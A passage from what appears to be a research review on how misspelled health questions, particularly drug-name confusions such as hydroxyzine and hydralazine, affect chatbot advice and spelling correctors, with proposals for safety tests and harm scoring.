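Now suppose that a researcher misspells 1,000 health questions. In 980 of them, the error only garbles a word. In the other 20, it turns the name of one drug into another, such as hydroxyzine into hydralazine. The system answers 80% of the original questions correctly in both groups. These numbers are invented:

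| Error | Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled word | 980 | 784 | 780 |
| Changed drug name | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 780 (78.0%) |

In the first group, the errors made 20 correct answers wrong and 16 wrong answers correct, for a net loss of four. In the second group, the 20 people whose drug name changed, the system answered about the wrong drug every time, so accuracy fell from 80% to zero. Average accuracy across both groups fell by only two points, or 2.5% of its original value, so the system would count as stable on Joshi's scale.

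The problem is even harder to see if the researcher marks answers against the drug name as typed. The system might then get 16 of the 20 right again, and average accuracy would be 79.6%, although all 20 people would still be reading about a medicine they don't take. To find these failures, a researcher has to record which drug each person meant and report results for the questions with changed names separately.

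## Tests of whether misspellings make health advice unsafe

An accuracy score counts a wrong answer about a blocked nose the same as one about chest pain. Safety tests assess what would happen to someone who followed the advice. At least one experiment has tested misspelled patient messages this way, and its best-known figure is easy to misread.

### Typos and advice to stay at home

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether medically irrelevant details change a model's advice. They used questions from 61 fictional cancer patients, whose records GPT-4 had written, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. They altered each message in nine ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone uncertain or colourful, adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or putting the text in all capitals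 or all lower case.

Four models replied to the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is built for medicine. All are several generations behind current chatbots. The smaller Llama model then labeled the advice in every reply on three points: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a test, scan or referral.

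A model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues ran each version three times and subtracted this ordinary variation. Their results are therefore in percentage points. Suppose that repeating an unaltered message changes the advice in 20 of 100 cases, and adding typos changes it in 27. The result is 7 points, although the relative increase is 35%. (The 20 and 27 are invented.)

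These are the results for advice about managing at home, averaged over the four models:

| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
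| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

In the paper covered by MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine alterations changed the advice about self-managing 7 to 9 percent of the time, counting changes in either direction. The news article reported that range as an increase in advice to self-manage. Typos increased changes towards managing at home by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Most of the other changes probably went the opposite way, from managing at home to getting care.

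The typos may still have done some harm. In cases where a clinician's answer was available, typos raised the share of patients wrongly told to manage at home by 1.8 percentage points. The models also withdrew a recommendation for a visit 1.9 points more often, although the rise in visits wrongly withdrawn (1.1 points) was not significant. There was no sign that typos led to fewer tests or referrals. Typos reduced care less than any of the other eight alterations did, for both self-management and visits.

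A program made the typos by inserting or replacing a letter at 3% of the characters, chosen at random. The paper's example has "pastV feWw days", "gshould" and "somekthing", so four of its 30 words are wrong (13%), compared with about 2% of words misspelled in the questions that people sent to the National Library of Medicine. The program also left the medication lists and diagnoses in the cancer records intact, and a random letter hardly ever turns one medical word into another. The experiment therefore shows how garbled words affect advice, but gives almost no evidence about what happens when a user types "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine".

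Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the test with the models' randomness turned off, but their text and table disagree about the results. In the text, they assume no ordinary variation and report that the alterations changed the advice in 24% of cases. The table gives 24.0% for the unaltered messages and 24.8% for those with typos. If the table is right, typos added less than one percentage point.

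In a further test on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, typos lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on whether the model read a case description, a conversation or a summary. Converting the text to lower case reduced it by 6.3 to 7.7 points, so the misspellings themselves may not have caused the drop. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, a study of harmful requests in general, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found that typos and rewordings can change a model's refusal into an unsafe answer, or the reverse.

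### Whether clinicians change their advice too

A doctor would presumably read "feWw days" as "few days" and give the same advice. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the typo experiment, told MIT News that follow-up work found models to be fragile to changes that don't affect clinicians. But neither of the two follow-up studies below tested spelling.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) altered only the gender, tone and format of cases. To change the format, they turned a case into an AI-generated conversation or a summary of one. The study's "clinicians" were 36 medical students. Their decisions were more stable than those of four models when gender or tone changed, but less stable when the format changed. With the changed format, the students recommended fewer tests and more self-management.

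The comparison for gender and tone uses mutual information, which measures how well a rater's first set of answers predicts the second. This measure can make a stable rater look unstable. For example, a model that recommends self-management to none of 100 patients, before or after the alteration, scores zero even though its advice never changes, because answers that are the same for every patient contain no information. The models in this study almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores may partly reflect this uniformity.

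In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, and again altered only gender and tone. They measured how often each rater agreed with the majority of three physicians who had read the original case. GPT-4o agreed 91.7% of the time on unaltered cases, slightly more than individual physicians (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful.

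They also separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the alteration. In these cases, the physicians' agreement changed by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. This is good evidence that the models reacted to details that didn't change the physicians' majority advice. It is weaker evidence that physicians are steadier than the models, because choosing cases where their majority advice stayed the same makes them look steadier.

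In both follow-up studies, the models recommended more care than the clinicians did, which is the opposite of the error in the news reports. In the 2026 study, altering the text often made this excess worse. Whether a model errs towards sending people home or to a clinic seems to depend on the model and on how the researchers ask, so a result from one set of models may not apply to another.

### Unsafe answers to correctly spelled questions

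Chatbots also give unsafe advice when nothing is misspelled. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, physicians rated it acceptable or problematic and marked what was wrong. They called an answer unsafe if acting on it could harm a patient.

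Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 5.0% of the time, Llama 13.1% and GPT-4o 13.5%. Problematic answers, a wider category, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Only one physician rated each answer, and the chatbots date from late 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

One of the physicians' labels, "poor writing", described the chatbot's answer, not the patient's question. Such an answer might be rambling, too technical or so long that the patient misses the crucial advice. Draelos and colleagues took the questions from a search engine's list of common searches and didn't misspell any of them. They say in their introduction that typos lead to worse answers, but their study doesn't test this.

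The study is still relevant to misspellings because the chatbots often accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which doctors need to remove urgently. Chatbots may also accept a mistyped drug name without questioning it.

All four chatbots gave a problematic answer to "How do you treat hypothermia?" Someone with an overheated relative might type that question when they meant "hyperthermia" (dangerously high body temperature). Even a perfect answer about hypothermia would then tell them to warm the patient up. (The mistake is constructed and was not part of the study.)

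### How one word can change the kind of question

Some health questions are risky as they stand. Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *What Patients Really Ask*, collected 4,012 questions that Google suggests under "People also ask" in searches for the 200 most prescribed medicines in the United States. GPT-5 sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
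| Ill-formed | Rests on a false belief | Why is metformin banned in the US? | 16.1% |
| Dangerous | Implies an intention to do something unsafe | Can humans take trazodone for dogs? | 7.5% |
| Benign | Neither of these | Is ibuprofen an antibiotic? | 76.4% |

These shares describe Google's suggestions, which a program clicked through at random, not questions from individual patients. They also do not show whether any of the ill-formed questions began as a misspelling.

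But a single wrong word or digit can move a question from one class to another. The questions in the pairs below are invented, except for the typed ibuprofen question, which Xiong and colleagues collected and classed as dangerous.

| What the person meant | What they typed | Change of class |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Zantac leave the US market in 2020? | Why did Xanax leave the US market in 2020? | Benign to ill-formed |
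| Can I take 2 ibuprofen 200 mg at once? | Can I take 2 ibuprofen 400 mg at once? | Benign to dangerous |
| Can I put otic drops in my eyes? | Can I put optic drops in my eyes? | Dangerous to benign |

In the first pair, a good system would point out that Xanax is still on sale, and the user might notice the wrong name. In the second, it would probably urge caution about the higher dose, and the user would lose little. The third pair is the worst because the person is holding ear drops but types a harmless-looking question about eye drops, to which the correct answer is yes.

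Xiong and colleagues also tested models' responses to the two risky classes. GPT-5 responded properly to 91% of ill-formed questions and 92% of dangerous ones, while Meditron, an older medical model, did so for 28% and 18%. GPT-5 also sorted the questions and judged the answers, so its own scores may be too high. Even a model with a perfect score would not help the person with the ear drops, because it can only challenge a danger that appears in the question.

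The boundaries between classes are also open to dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that 800 mg of ibuprofen is safe for most adults, and GPT-5 said it was generally acceptable. Xiong and colleagues treat both replies as failures because the usual limit without a prescription is 400 mg per dose. But doctors prescribe 800 mg doses, so the right reply depends on who is asking. A safety test therefore needs clinicians to decide what a good answer is.

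### The missing test

No published test seems to pair safe health questions with misspelled versions, sort the errors into homophones, visually similar characters, swapped characters and dropped characters, and score the harm. Some studies do part of this. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) adds, deletes, swaps and replaces letters in medical questions, but doesn't separate the errors that change a question's meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites research showing that small errors in drug names can lead to prescribing mistakes, but its own sample misspelling is "diabetees", which it classes as harmless.

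*Jais 3* (2026) describes the nearest match to such a test, a set of training examples for an Arabic chatbot. In Arabic, leaving out a dot can turn one word into another. When native speakers gave an earlier version of the model questions containing errors, it almost always identified the intended meaning, except when the error produced a real word.

The developers then built 20,000 examples of misspellings with more than one plausible correction. The desired response was to ask what the user meant whenever a guess could mislead. They left these examples out of the final training run but used 5,131 others in which the intended question was still clear. The 20,000 examples come closest to separating misspellings that garble a question from those that change its meaning, but they are for training, cover general topics and have no harm scores.

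### Building the pairs

A test of misspelled health questions could borrow a rule from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which tests whether graders notice harmful mistakes in medical answers. In that paper, a model inserts exactly one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Each misspelled copy of a question would likewise contain one error, and the record would state what the person meant. In some copies, the error would only garble a word, to check that the system doesn't become too suspicious of misspellings.

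These constructed pairs show one example of each type:

| Type of error | Meant | Typed | Right behaviour | Harm if the system accepts the typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone | How many aural drops for my son's ear infection? | How many oral drops for my son's ear infection? | Ask | Medium |
| Visually similar characters | How much Lodine can I take for my knee? | How much iodine can I take for my knee? | Ask | Low |
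| Swapped characters | Can I drink wine with fluoxetine? | Can I drink wine with fluoextine? | Answer | None |
| Dropped characters | Father prostrate after working in heat, what to do | Father prostate after working in heat, what to do | Warn | High |

The harm levels come from a five-step scale (none, very low, low, medium, high) that *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses to grade health answers. The levels given here are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

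The test also needs the correctly spelled version of each question, because chatbots can confuse names that nobody has misspelled. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) describes a chatbot that asked about a prescription for methotrexate, which treats cancer and arthritis, when the patient's notes mentioned only methadone, an opioid. If a system makes the same mistake with both spellings, the misspelling didn't cause it. Running each version several times, as in the 2025 typo experiment, would separate the effect of the spelling from ordinary variation in the answers.

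### Choosing the right behaviour

Two or more clinicians would read each typed question without knowing what the person meant, and choose one of three labels. "Answer" means only one reading is likely. "Ask" means another reading is likely enough, and would change the advice enough, to justify a clarifying question. "Warn" means the reply should begin with safety advice because waiting for clarification could be dangerous. This resembles the redirection that Sambara and colleagues recommend for questions based on a false belief.

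A simple calculation can help clinicians to choose between "answer" and "ask". Let p be the chance that the person meant the other word, and let a harmful answer cost w times as much as a needless question. Taking the typed word at face value costs p × w on average. Asking costs 1 − p, because the question is needless whenever the typed word was right. Asking is better if

p > 1 / (1 + w)

If a harmful answer is 10 times as bad as a needless question, the system should ask when p, the chance of a mistake, is above 1/11, or about 9%. If 1% of people who type "How do you treat hypothermia?" mean hyperthermia, the label should be "answer". If the user adds "he has been working in the sun all day", p is far above 9%, and the label should be "warn" because heatstroke can kill quickly. Clinicians would have to estimate p.

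Systems will probably do worst on the questions labelled "ask". *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on how urgently patients need care, reported accuracy of 66.9% when the patient had given enough information and 33.5% when they hadn't.

### Scoring the harm

Counting errors without considering their severity can rank systems in the wrong order. *ELICITED* (2026) compares models' judgements of urgency with hospital records on a five-level scale and counts how many levels too low each judgement is. The models' ranking depended on whether the test counted all underestimates or only the larger ones.

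This example uses invented numbers to score two imaginary systems, each given 100 typed questions. Clinicians have labelled 90 of the questions "answer", six "ask" and four "warn". A system loses 1 point for asking a needless question, 5 for answering an "ask" question literally, and 10 for leaving out a needed warning.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when it should | 90 of 90 | 78 of 90 |
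| Asked when it should | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Warned when it should | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right behaviour overall | 90% | 87% |
| Harm points | 6 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 70 | 12 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 17 |

System A assumes that every word is typed as intended. It has a better plain percentage than System B but does about four times as much harm. System B asks 12 people needless questions and fails to ask in one case where it should have.

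The weights are judgements, so testers should report whether different weights would change the ranking. If every error added 1 penalty point, System A would win with 10 points to System B's 13. If a literal answer and a missing warning had the same weight, System B would win when that weight was more than 1.33 times the weight of a needless question. Testers should also report harm and needless questions separately, much as *Sense and Sensitivity*, by Gourabathina and colleagues, separates harm from unnecessary care.

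The test would need many more dangerous cases than most existing tests include. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that its four best configurations never rated an emergency two or more levels too low. But only 26 of its messages were emergencies, and a system that made this error in one emergency out of nine would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 26. Researchers would need about 300 "warn" questions, with no failures, to show with similar confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of the warnings it should give.

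## Trials of correcting the spelling before answering

Correcting the spelling of a question before searching for an answer helps search tools find relevant pages. But spelling correctors also change some correct words and miss most errors that produce another real word.

### How a corrector chooses a word

A typical corrector works in four steps, which Lu illustrates with the misspelling "diagnost". The corrector flags the word because it isn't in its dictionary. It lists similar words, such as "diagnose", "diagnosed" and "diagnosis", and ranks them. Then it either replaces the misspelling with the top-ranked word or leaves it unchanged. The ranking should depend on the neighbouring words, since "the diagnost" probably means "the diagnosis" and "was diagnost" probably means "was diagnosed".

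The classic way to rank candidates is the noisy-channel rule, which is also behind Jurafsky and Martin's "acress" example:

P(intended given typed) ∝ P(intended) × P(typed given intended)

The first factor on the right is how often people mean a particular word, and the second is how often people who mean it type this exact string. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the corrector only has to compare the products for different candidates.

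Take "hydroxazine", which is one edit from hydroxyzine (for itching and anxiety) and two from hydralazine (for blood pressure). Suppose that equal numbers of people ask about each drug, and that people who mean hydroxyzine are 100 times as likely to type "hydroxazine". The odds are then 100 to 1 for hydroxyzine. Now suppose the question is "Will hydroxazine affect my blood pressure?", and that a mention of blood pressure favours hydralazine 50 to 1. The odds fall to 100/50, or 2 to 1. (All these odds are invented.)

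The corrector picks hydroxyzine both times, but its chance of being wrong rises from about 1% to 33%, far above the 9% threshold for asking the user in the earlier example. If a corrector passes on only the word it picked, the rest of the system cannot distinguish the two cases.

A dictionary-based corrector doesn't help someone who types "hydralazine" but means hydroxyzine. The National Library of Medicine's *Non-word Spelling (1-To-1)* page describes a typical design, which flags only words missing from the dictionary and considers only replacements within two edits. It doesn't flag "hydralazine" because the word is in the dictionary, and it wouldn't suggest hydroxyzine anyway because that is more than two edits away.

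Checking valid words as well would have limited benefit, because most people who type a valid drug name mean that drug. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who mean hydroxyzine type "hydralazine". If equal numbers ask about each drug, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that a typed "hydralazine" is right. If questions about hydroxyzine are 50 times as likely to mention itching, the odds are still 20 to 1 for hydralazine when itching is mentioned. A corrector that changed the word in those questions would mislead 20 people for each one it helped.

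### Singh's search trial

Singh tested whether correcting spelling helps a search tool find useful passages. The trial used 103 of the 104 library questions from the error count and 1,935 passages that assessors had graded for relevance. Singh compared four correctors. Each flagged any word missing from the error count's word list, which was drawn from these passages. The cautious corrector accepted only replacements one edit away that occurred at least five times in the passages. The standard corrector accepted any listed word within two edits. A context-aware version used neighbouring words to choose between equally close candidates. The fourth was SymSpell, a fast open-source program.

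The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. For each question, it takes 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage in the search results, and then averages these values. If the first relevant passage is in first place for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58. These are the results for keyword search:

| Text corrected | Cautious corrector | Standard corrector |
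|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Passages only | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| Questions only | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Both | 0.682 | 0.691 |

Nearly all the benefit came from correcting the questions. The rise from 0.633 to 0.691 is useful but modest. The same rise would result from moving the first relevant passage from second place to first for 12 of the 103 questions. Singh counted a passage as relevant even if assessors had graded it only "related", so a good score doesn't mean the passage answers the question.

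Correcting the passages did little because professionals wrote them and they contain few misspellings. With a second search method, correcting only the passages lowered the score from 0.667 to 0.656. Singh attributes this to a shift in how the search weights words. The corrector's word list may also have contributed. It included only words that occur at least twice in the passages, so the corrector could replace a valid medical term that occurs once.

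The context-aware corrector scored the same as the standard one, and SymSpell reached only 0.641. Singh suggests that SymSpell did worse because its method, which compares words after deleting letters from them, handles substitutions badly. That explanation is doubtful, because the method can match a substitution. Deleting the k from "tabkets" and the l from "tablets" leaves "tabets" both times. The cause seems more likely to be SymSpell's settings or Singh's implementation of it.

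Singh didn't test neural search, which compares numerical representations of texts instead of their exact words, but spelling errors are a problem there too. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a small Llama model with this kind of search answered 37.6% of one set of general questions correctly, but only 23.0% after the researchers added spelling errors.

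### What the correctors did to the words

A better search score doesn't show that the corrections were right. Singh also compared the changes with the assessors' paraphrases of the questions. The percentages come from samples of up to 100 changes per corrector.

| | Cautious | Standard | Context-aware | SymSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total changes | 90 | 180 | 180 | 66 |
| Restored the paraphrase's word | 18.9% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
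| "Partial improvement" | 70.0% | 70.0% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Changed a word that was already in the paraphrase | 8.9% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Old and new words both in the paraphrase | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Singh's label "partial improvement" is generous, because it covers any change from one word that isn't in the paraphrase to another that isn't there either. If someone types "hydroxazine", the paraphrase has "hydroxyzine", and the corrector chooses "hydralazine", this dangerous change would count as a partial improvement.

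Some of the partial improvements were probably correct, because the assessors left many details out of their paraphrases. If the corrector fixed the spelling of one of those details, the change would also be counted as a partial improvement. The cautious corrector's true success rate could therefore be anywhere between 19% and 91%. In Singh's own example of a partial improvement, the corrector wrongly changed "affeccts" to "effects", which is two edits away, instead of the obvious "affects", which is only one.

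The standard corrector's extra changes appear to have done more harm than good. The cautious corrector restored 17 words and changed 8 that were already right. Rough estimates scaled up from the sample suggest that the standard corrector restored about 22 words and changed about 29 that were right. Its 90 additional changes therefore fixed about five more words and spoiled about 21 more, while raising the search score by only 0.009. The context-aware corrector made almost the same changes as the standard one, and the sample of its changes gives 16 words restored and 22 spoiled.

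Search can improve despite so many bad changes because it depends mainly on rare words. Changing "hydrslazine" to "hydralazine" lets the search find the drug, while changing "son" to "do" hardly affects the ranking. But a language model answering the corrected question would be missing the word that identifies the patient as the writer's son, who may be a child and need a smaller dose.

Rare but serious failures also barely change the average. Sending one person to pages about the wrong drug lowers the score by at most 1/103, or just under 0.01. Singh recommends the cautious corrector for questions about medicines, where a false correction does more harm than a missed one. Even that corrector depends on a good word list. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) likewise notes that spell checkers often flag specialist or new terms such as "agentic".

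### Using the neighbouring words

Spelling correctors that use context can fix some real-word errors. In *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2015) ran 150 forum posts about the antidepressant Zoloft through Google's spell checker. The checker changed "I took tree pills" to "I took three pills", but it also changed "I'm no chemist" to "I'm no chemistry".

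Zhou and colleagues judged 231 of the 271 changes (85%) appropriate. That figure leaves out any errors the system missed, and only 12 of the changes involved drug names. They also classed 85 of the errors as valid words that were wrong in context, but many of these may have been spacing errors, because a separate breakdown of the same 271 changes lists exactly 85 extra spaces.

The National Library of Medicine built CSpell to correct spelling in health questions from the public. *Spell checker for consumer language (CSpell)* (Lu, Aronson and colleagues, 2019) describes how it ranks candidate corrections in two stages. CSpell first scores how much each candidate looks and sounds like the typed word, and keeps those with at least 92% of the top score. It then checks how well the remaining candidates fit with the two words on either side, using patterns learned from 17,139 articles on government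 health websites. If the context doesn't identify a best candidate, CSpell uses the noisy-channel score.

Lu shows how this works for "havy", which has four plausible corrections. A higher context score means a better fit:

| Typed | heavy | have | hay | wavy | CSpell's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| havy duty | 0.060 | −0.030 | −0.005 | 0.007 | heavy duty |
| havy diabetes | −0.007 | 0.059 | −0.052 | −0.081 | have diabetes |
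| havy fever | −0.1331 | 0.2280 | 0.2292 | −0.0391 | hay fever |
| havy lines | −0.017 | −0.041 | −0.070 | 0.150 | wavy lines |

CSpell corrects "havy fever" to "hay fever" rather than "have fever" by a context-score margin of only 0.0012. The noisy-channel score is more than 450 times higher for "have" than for "hay", but CSpell doesn't use it here because the context score comes first. Someone who meant "have fever" could therefore get advice about an allergy. In a full question, such as "I havy fever, what should I do?", the extra words might reverse the result.

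The National Library of Medicine's *Performance Tests on Test Set* page reports how CSpell performed on the 224 questions in the library's second collection. The counts for important terms are estimates based on the library's published percentages.

| | All text | Important terms |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to correct | 1,178 | 256 |
| Changes CSpell made | 982 | 207 |
| Right correction | 747 | 156 |
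| Error changed to something else that was wrong | 127 | 34 |
| Correct text changed | 108 | 17 |

CSpell did much better than the library's earlier corrector, by Kilicoglu and colleagues, which made 565 correct changes on the same test. But about a quarter of CSpell's changes to important terms (51) were wrong. A search tool or language model would then receive a wrong word that looks properly spelled, with no sign of the original misspelling.

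### CSpell and real-word errors

CSpell corrects few real-word errors. It made 743 right corrections when the library left these errors out of the test. Including them added 204 errors but only four right corrections. The estimates for important terms are similar, at about four more right corrections for 32 more errors. These differences are rough, because adding errors to the answer key can also change how the library scores other corrections. Still, CSpell probably missed most of the real-word errors that could change a question's meaning.

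The National Library of Medicine reports that CSpell's real-word functions raised the number of correct corrections by 17 on its other collection, which has 471 questions. Most of the gain came from fixing spacing errors, such as "on set" for "onset". Only about five of the 17 came from replacing one valid word with another, although annotators had marked 153 errors that needed such a replacement.

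The National Library of Medicine's *Real-word Spelling (1-To-1)* page lists five words that the spelling corrector CSpell fixed. It changed "bowl" to "bowel" and "small" to "smell", and the other three were everyday words. Its mistakes included changing "causes" to "cases" in "What are some causes of anorexia". It also failed to correct "tried" to "tired" and "access" to "excess".

Strict rules explain why CSpell makes so few of these changes. By default, it considers replacing a valid word only if the word has at most 10 letters and occurs at least 65 times in the library's reference articles. The replacement must have the same code as the typed word in two systems that represent pronunciation, and it must fit the context much better. Here is how the length and sound rules apply to some of the earlier examples:

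| Typed | Meant | 10 letters or fewer | Same sound codes | Can CSpell suggest the intended word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ilium | ileum | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if it passes the other rules |
| oral | aural | Yes | No | No |
| prostate | prostrate | Yes | No | No |
| hypertension | hypotension | No | No | No |
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | No | No | No |

"Oral" and "aural" fail the sound rule even though many people pronounce them identically, because one of the two codes keeps a word's first letter.

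The developers had good reason to be strict. In one test on the 471 questions, when they loosened the requirement that the replacement fit the context better, CSpell made 212 more changes without increasing the number of correct ones. As in the hydralazine example, most valid words are the ones people meant, so even a fairly good clue produces many more false alarms than repairs.

### Language models as correctors

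A language model can use the whole question to work out what someone meant, so it might catch errors that CSpell can't. Most of the medical evidence on this comes from speech transcripts, where the errors were made by transcription software rather than by people typing.

For *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, researchers collected 191 simulated medical consultations from Nigeria, the UK and the US. Six speech recognition systems transcribed them, and language models then corrected the transcripts without access to the audio. The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. These are the rates before and after correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model:

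| System that made the transcript | Nigeria | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Correction improved Canary-1B's poor transcripts but made Gemini's better ones worse, probably because a good transcript has fewer errors to fix and just as many correct words to spoil. Most typed health questions also have few errors to fix, since people misspell only about 2% of their words.

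The model fixed about two thirds of the medical terms that were wrong by fewer than five characters, such as "fexifenadine" for the allergy drug fexofenadine. It did poorly when the diabetes drug metformin was mixed up with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The two-thirds figure doesn't separate errors that produce a nonexistent word from errors that produce the name of another drug. Amoxicillin and ampicillin are only two edits apart, so a mix-up between them would count as a small error, as "fexifenadine" does.

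In the Nigerian consultations transcribed by Canary-1B, correction reduced the number of wrongly substituted medications by 44 but increased the number of added medications, which nobody had mentioned, by 12. An added drug may be worse than a garbled one because a reader has no reason to question it. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports more generally that average word error rates hide the damage done by correctors that work without the audio.

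*MedSpeak* (2026) describes a more specialized corrector that combines a language model trained for the task with a database of how medical terms sound and relate to each other. Its word error rate on spoken medical questions was 2.99%, compared with 7.72% for uncorrected transcripts. A trained model without the database had a rate of 3.58%, so the database added little. MedSpeak also answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, while a trained model given the true text answered 92.5% correctly. A corrector can't produce a better transcript than the true text, so some of MedSpeak's accuracy must come from something other than better spelling.

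### Limiting overcorrection

Language models tend to overcorrect typed text, too. The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) explains that they often replace unusual but correct expressions with more common ones. In one example, the writer began a phrase for a graduation party with the wrong character, one that sounds similar to the right one. The model kept the wrong character and changed the next one, which turned the event into a birthday party. A model that does this might replace a rare drug name with a common one.

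One remedy is to restrict which replacements a model can make. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a corrector for Chinese search queries that considers only characters that sound or look like the typed ones. It outperformed the other correctors tested on two collections of queries. The restriction would stop a medical corrector from replacing a word with a synonym, but not from changing ileum to ilium, which look and sound alike.

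Another remedy is to have the model correct the same text several times and keep only the changes that most versions share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that this reduced unnecessary changes to grammar. Voting removes changes that a model makes only occasionally, but it would keep the wrong drug name if the model replaced a rare name with a common one nearly every time.

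### Banning corrections between confusable pairs

Singh proposes a more direct rule for medicine. The system would keep a list of confusable pairs, such as ileum and ilium, and never change one member of a pair into the other. Singh didn't test this rule. Its effect depends on what the person typed:

| Typed | Meant | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypotension | hypotension | A corrector could change it to "hypertension" | The word stays right |
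| hydroxazine | hydroxyzine | A corrector could change it to "hydralazine" | No difference |
| hydralazine | hydroxyzine | A dictionary-based corrector leaves it alone | No difference |
| inflamed ilium | inflamed ileum | A context-based corrector might fix it | The error stays |

The ban clearly helps in the first case. But a dictionary-based corrector, like the four that Singh tested, never changes a word on its word list, so it could change "hypotension" to "hypertension" only if the list lacked "hypotension". Adding both words of every confusable pair to the list would give the same protection as the ban and also let the corrector recognize those words as valid.

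The ban on swapping certain pairs of words matters more for correctors that can change valid words, such as CSpell and language models. A language model may not reliably follow an instruction to obey the ban, so a separate program should compare the text before and after correction and undo any forbidden change. The program needs a list of word pairs that covers more than the drug names in existing safety lists.

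In the second case, Singh's ban as worded doesn't apply, because "hydroxazine" isn't a member of any pair. A broader rule would stop the corrector from choosing silently whenever both members of a pair are plausible corrections, and the system would keep both drugs as possibilities until it had more information. The reason for such a rule, given in *Jais 3*, is that silently correcting an ambiguous misspelling can change the request.

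A ban cannot fix the third case, because the user made the mistake and the corrector changes nothing. In the fourth, the ban does harm because it blocks every swap within a pair, including the correct repair. A developer could allow exceptions when the context is very clear, but CSpell's results suggest that clarity is hard to judge automatically.

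## Trials of detecting doubtful words, asking the user and training on misspellings

A system that can't determine which drug a misspelled name refers to can flag the name and ask the user instead of guessing. Developers can also train the model on misspelled text so that it handles errors without asking. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on garbled words or missing details, and hardly ever on cases where the user types one medical word in place of another.

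### Detecting misspelled drug names

A dictionary check flags every name that isn't on its list, including correctly spelled names of new drugs. Lu and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed CSpell, wanted a detector that would work on names outside its training data. They took 69,824 correctly spelled names from RxNorm, a US database of standard drug names, and made misspelled copies by randomly inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They trained two language models on 60% of the names: BERTDrug, which splits each name into tokens, and CharBERTDrug, which builds up each word from its letters.

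The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged names that are misspelled, and recall, the share of misspelled names that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERTDrug did best on 13,965 names held back from training and one misspelled copy of each. Its precision was 0.787 and its recall 0.947, which gives an F1 of 0.859.

The scores fell on names from nursing-home records, where the errors were real, such as "Zorfan" for the anti-nausea drug Zofran. These are the results for 1,922 names that were not in the training data:

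| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharBERTDrug | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 30 |
| BERTDrug | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 28 |
| Dictionary check | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 70 |

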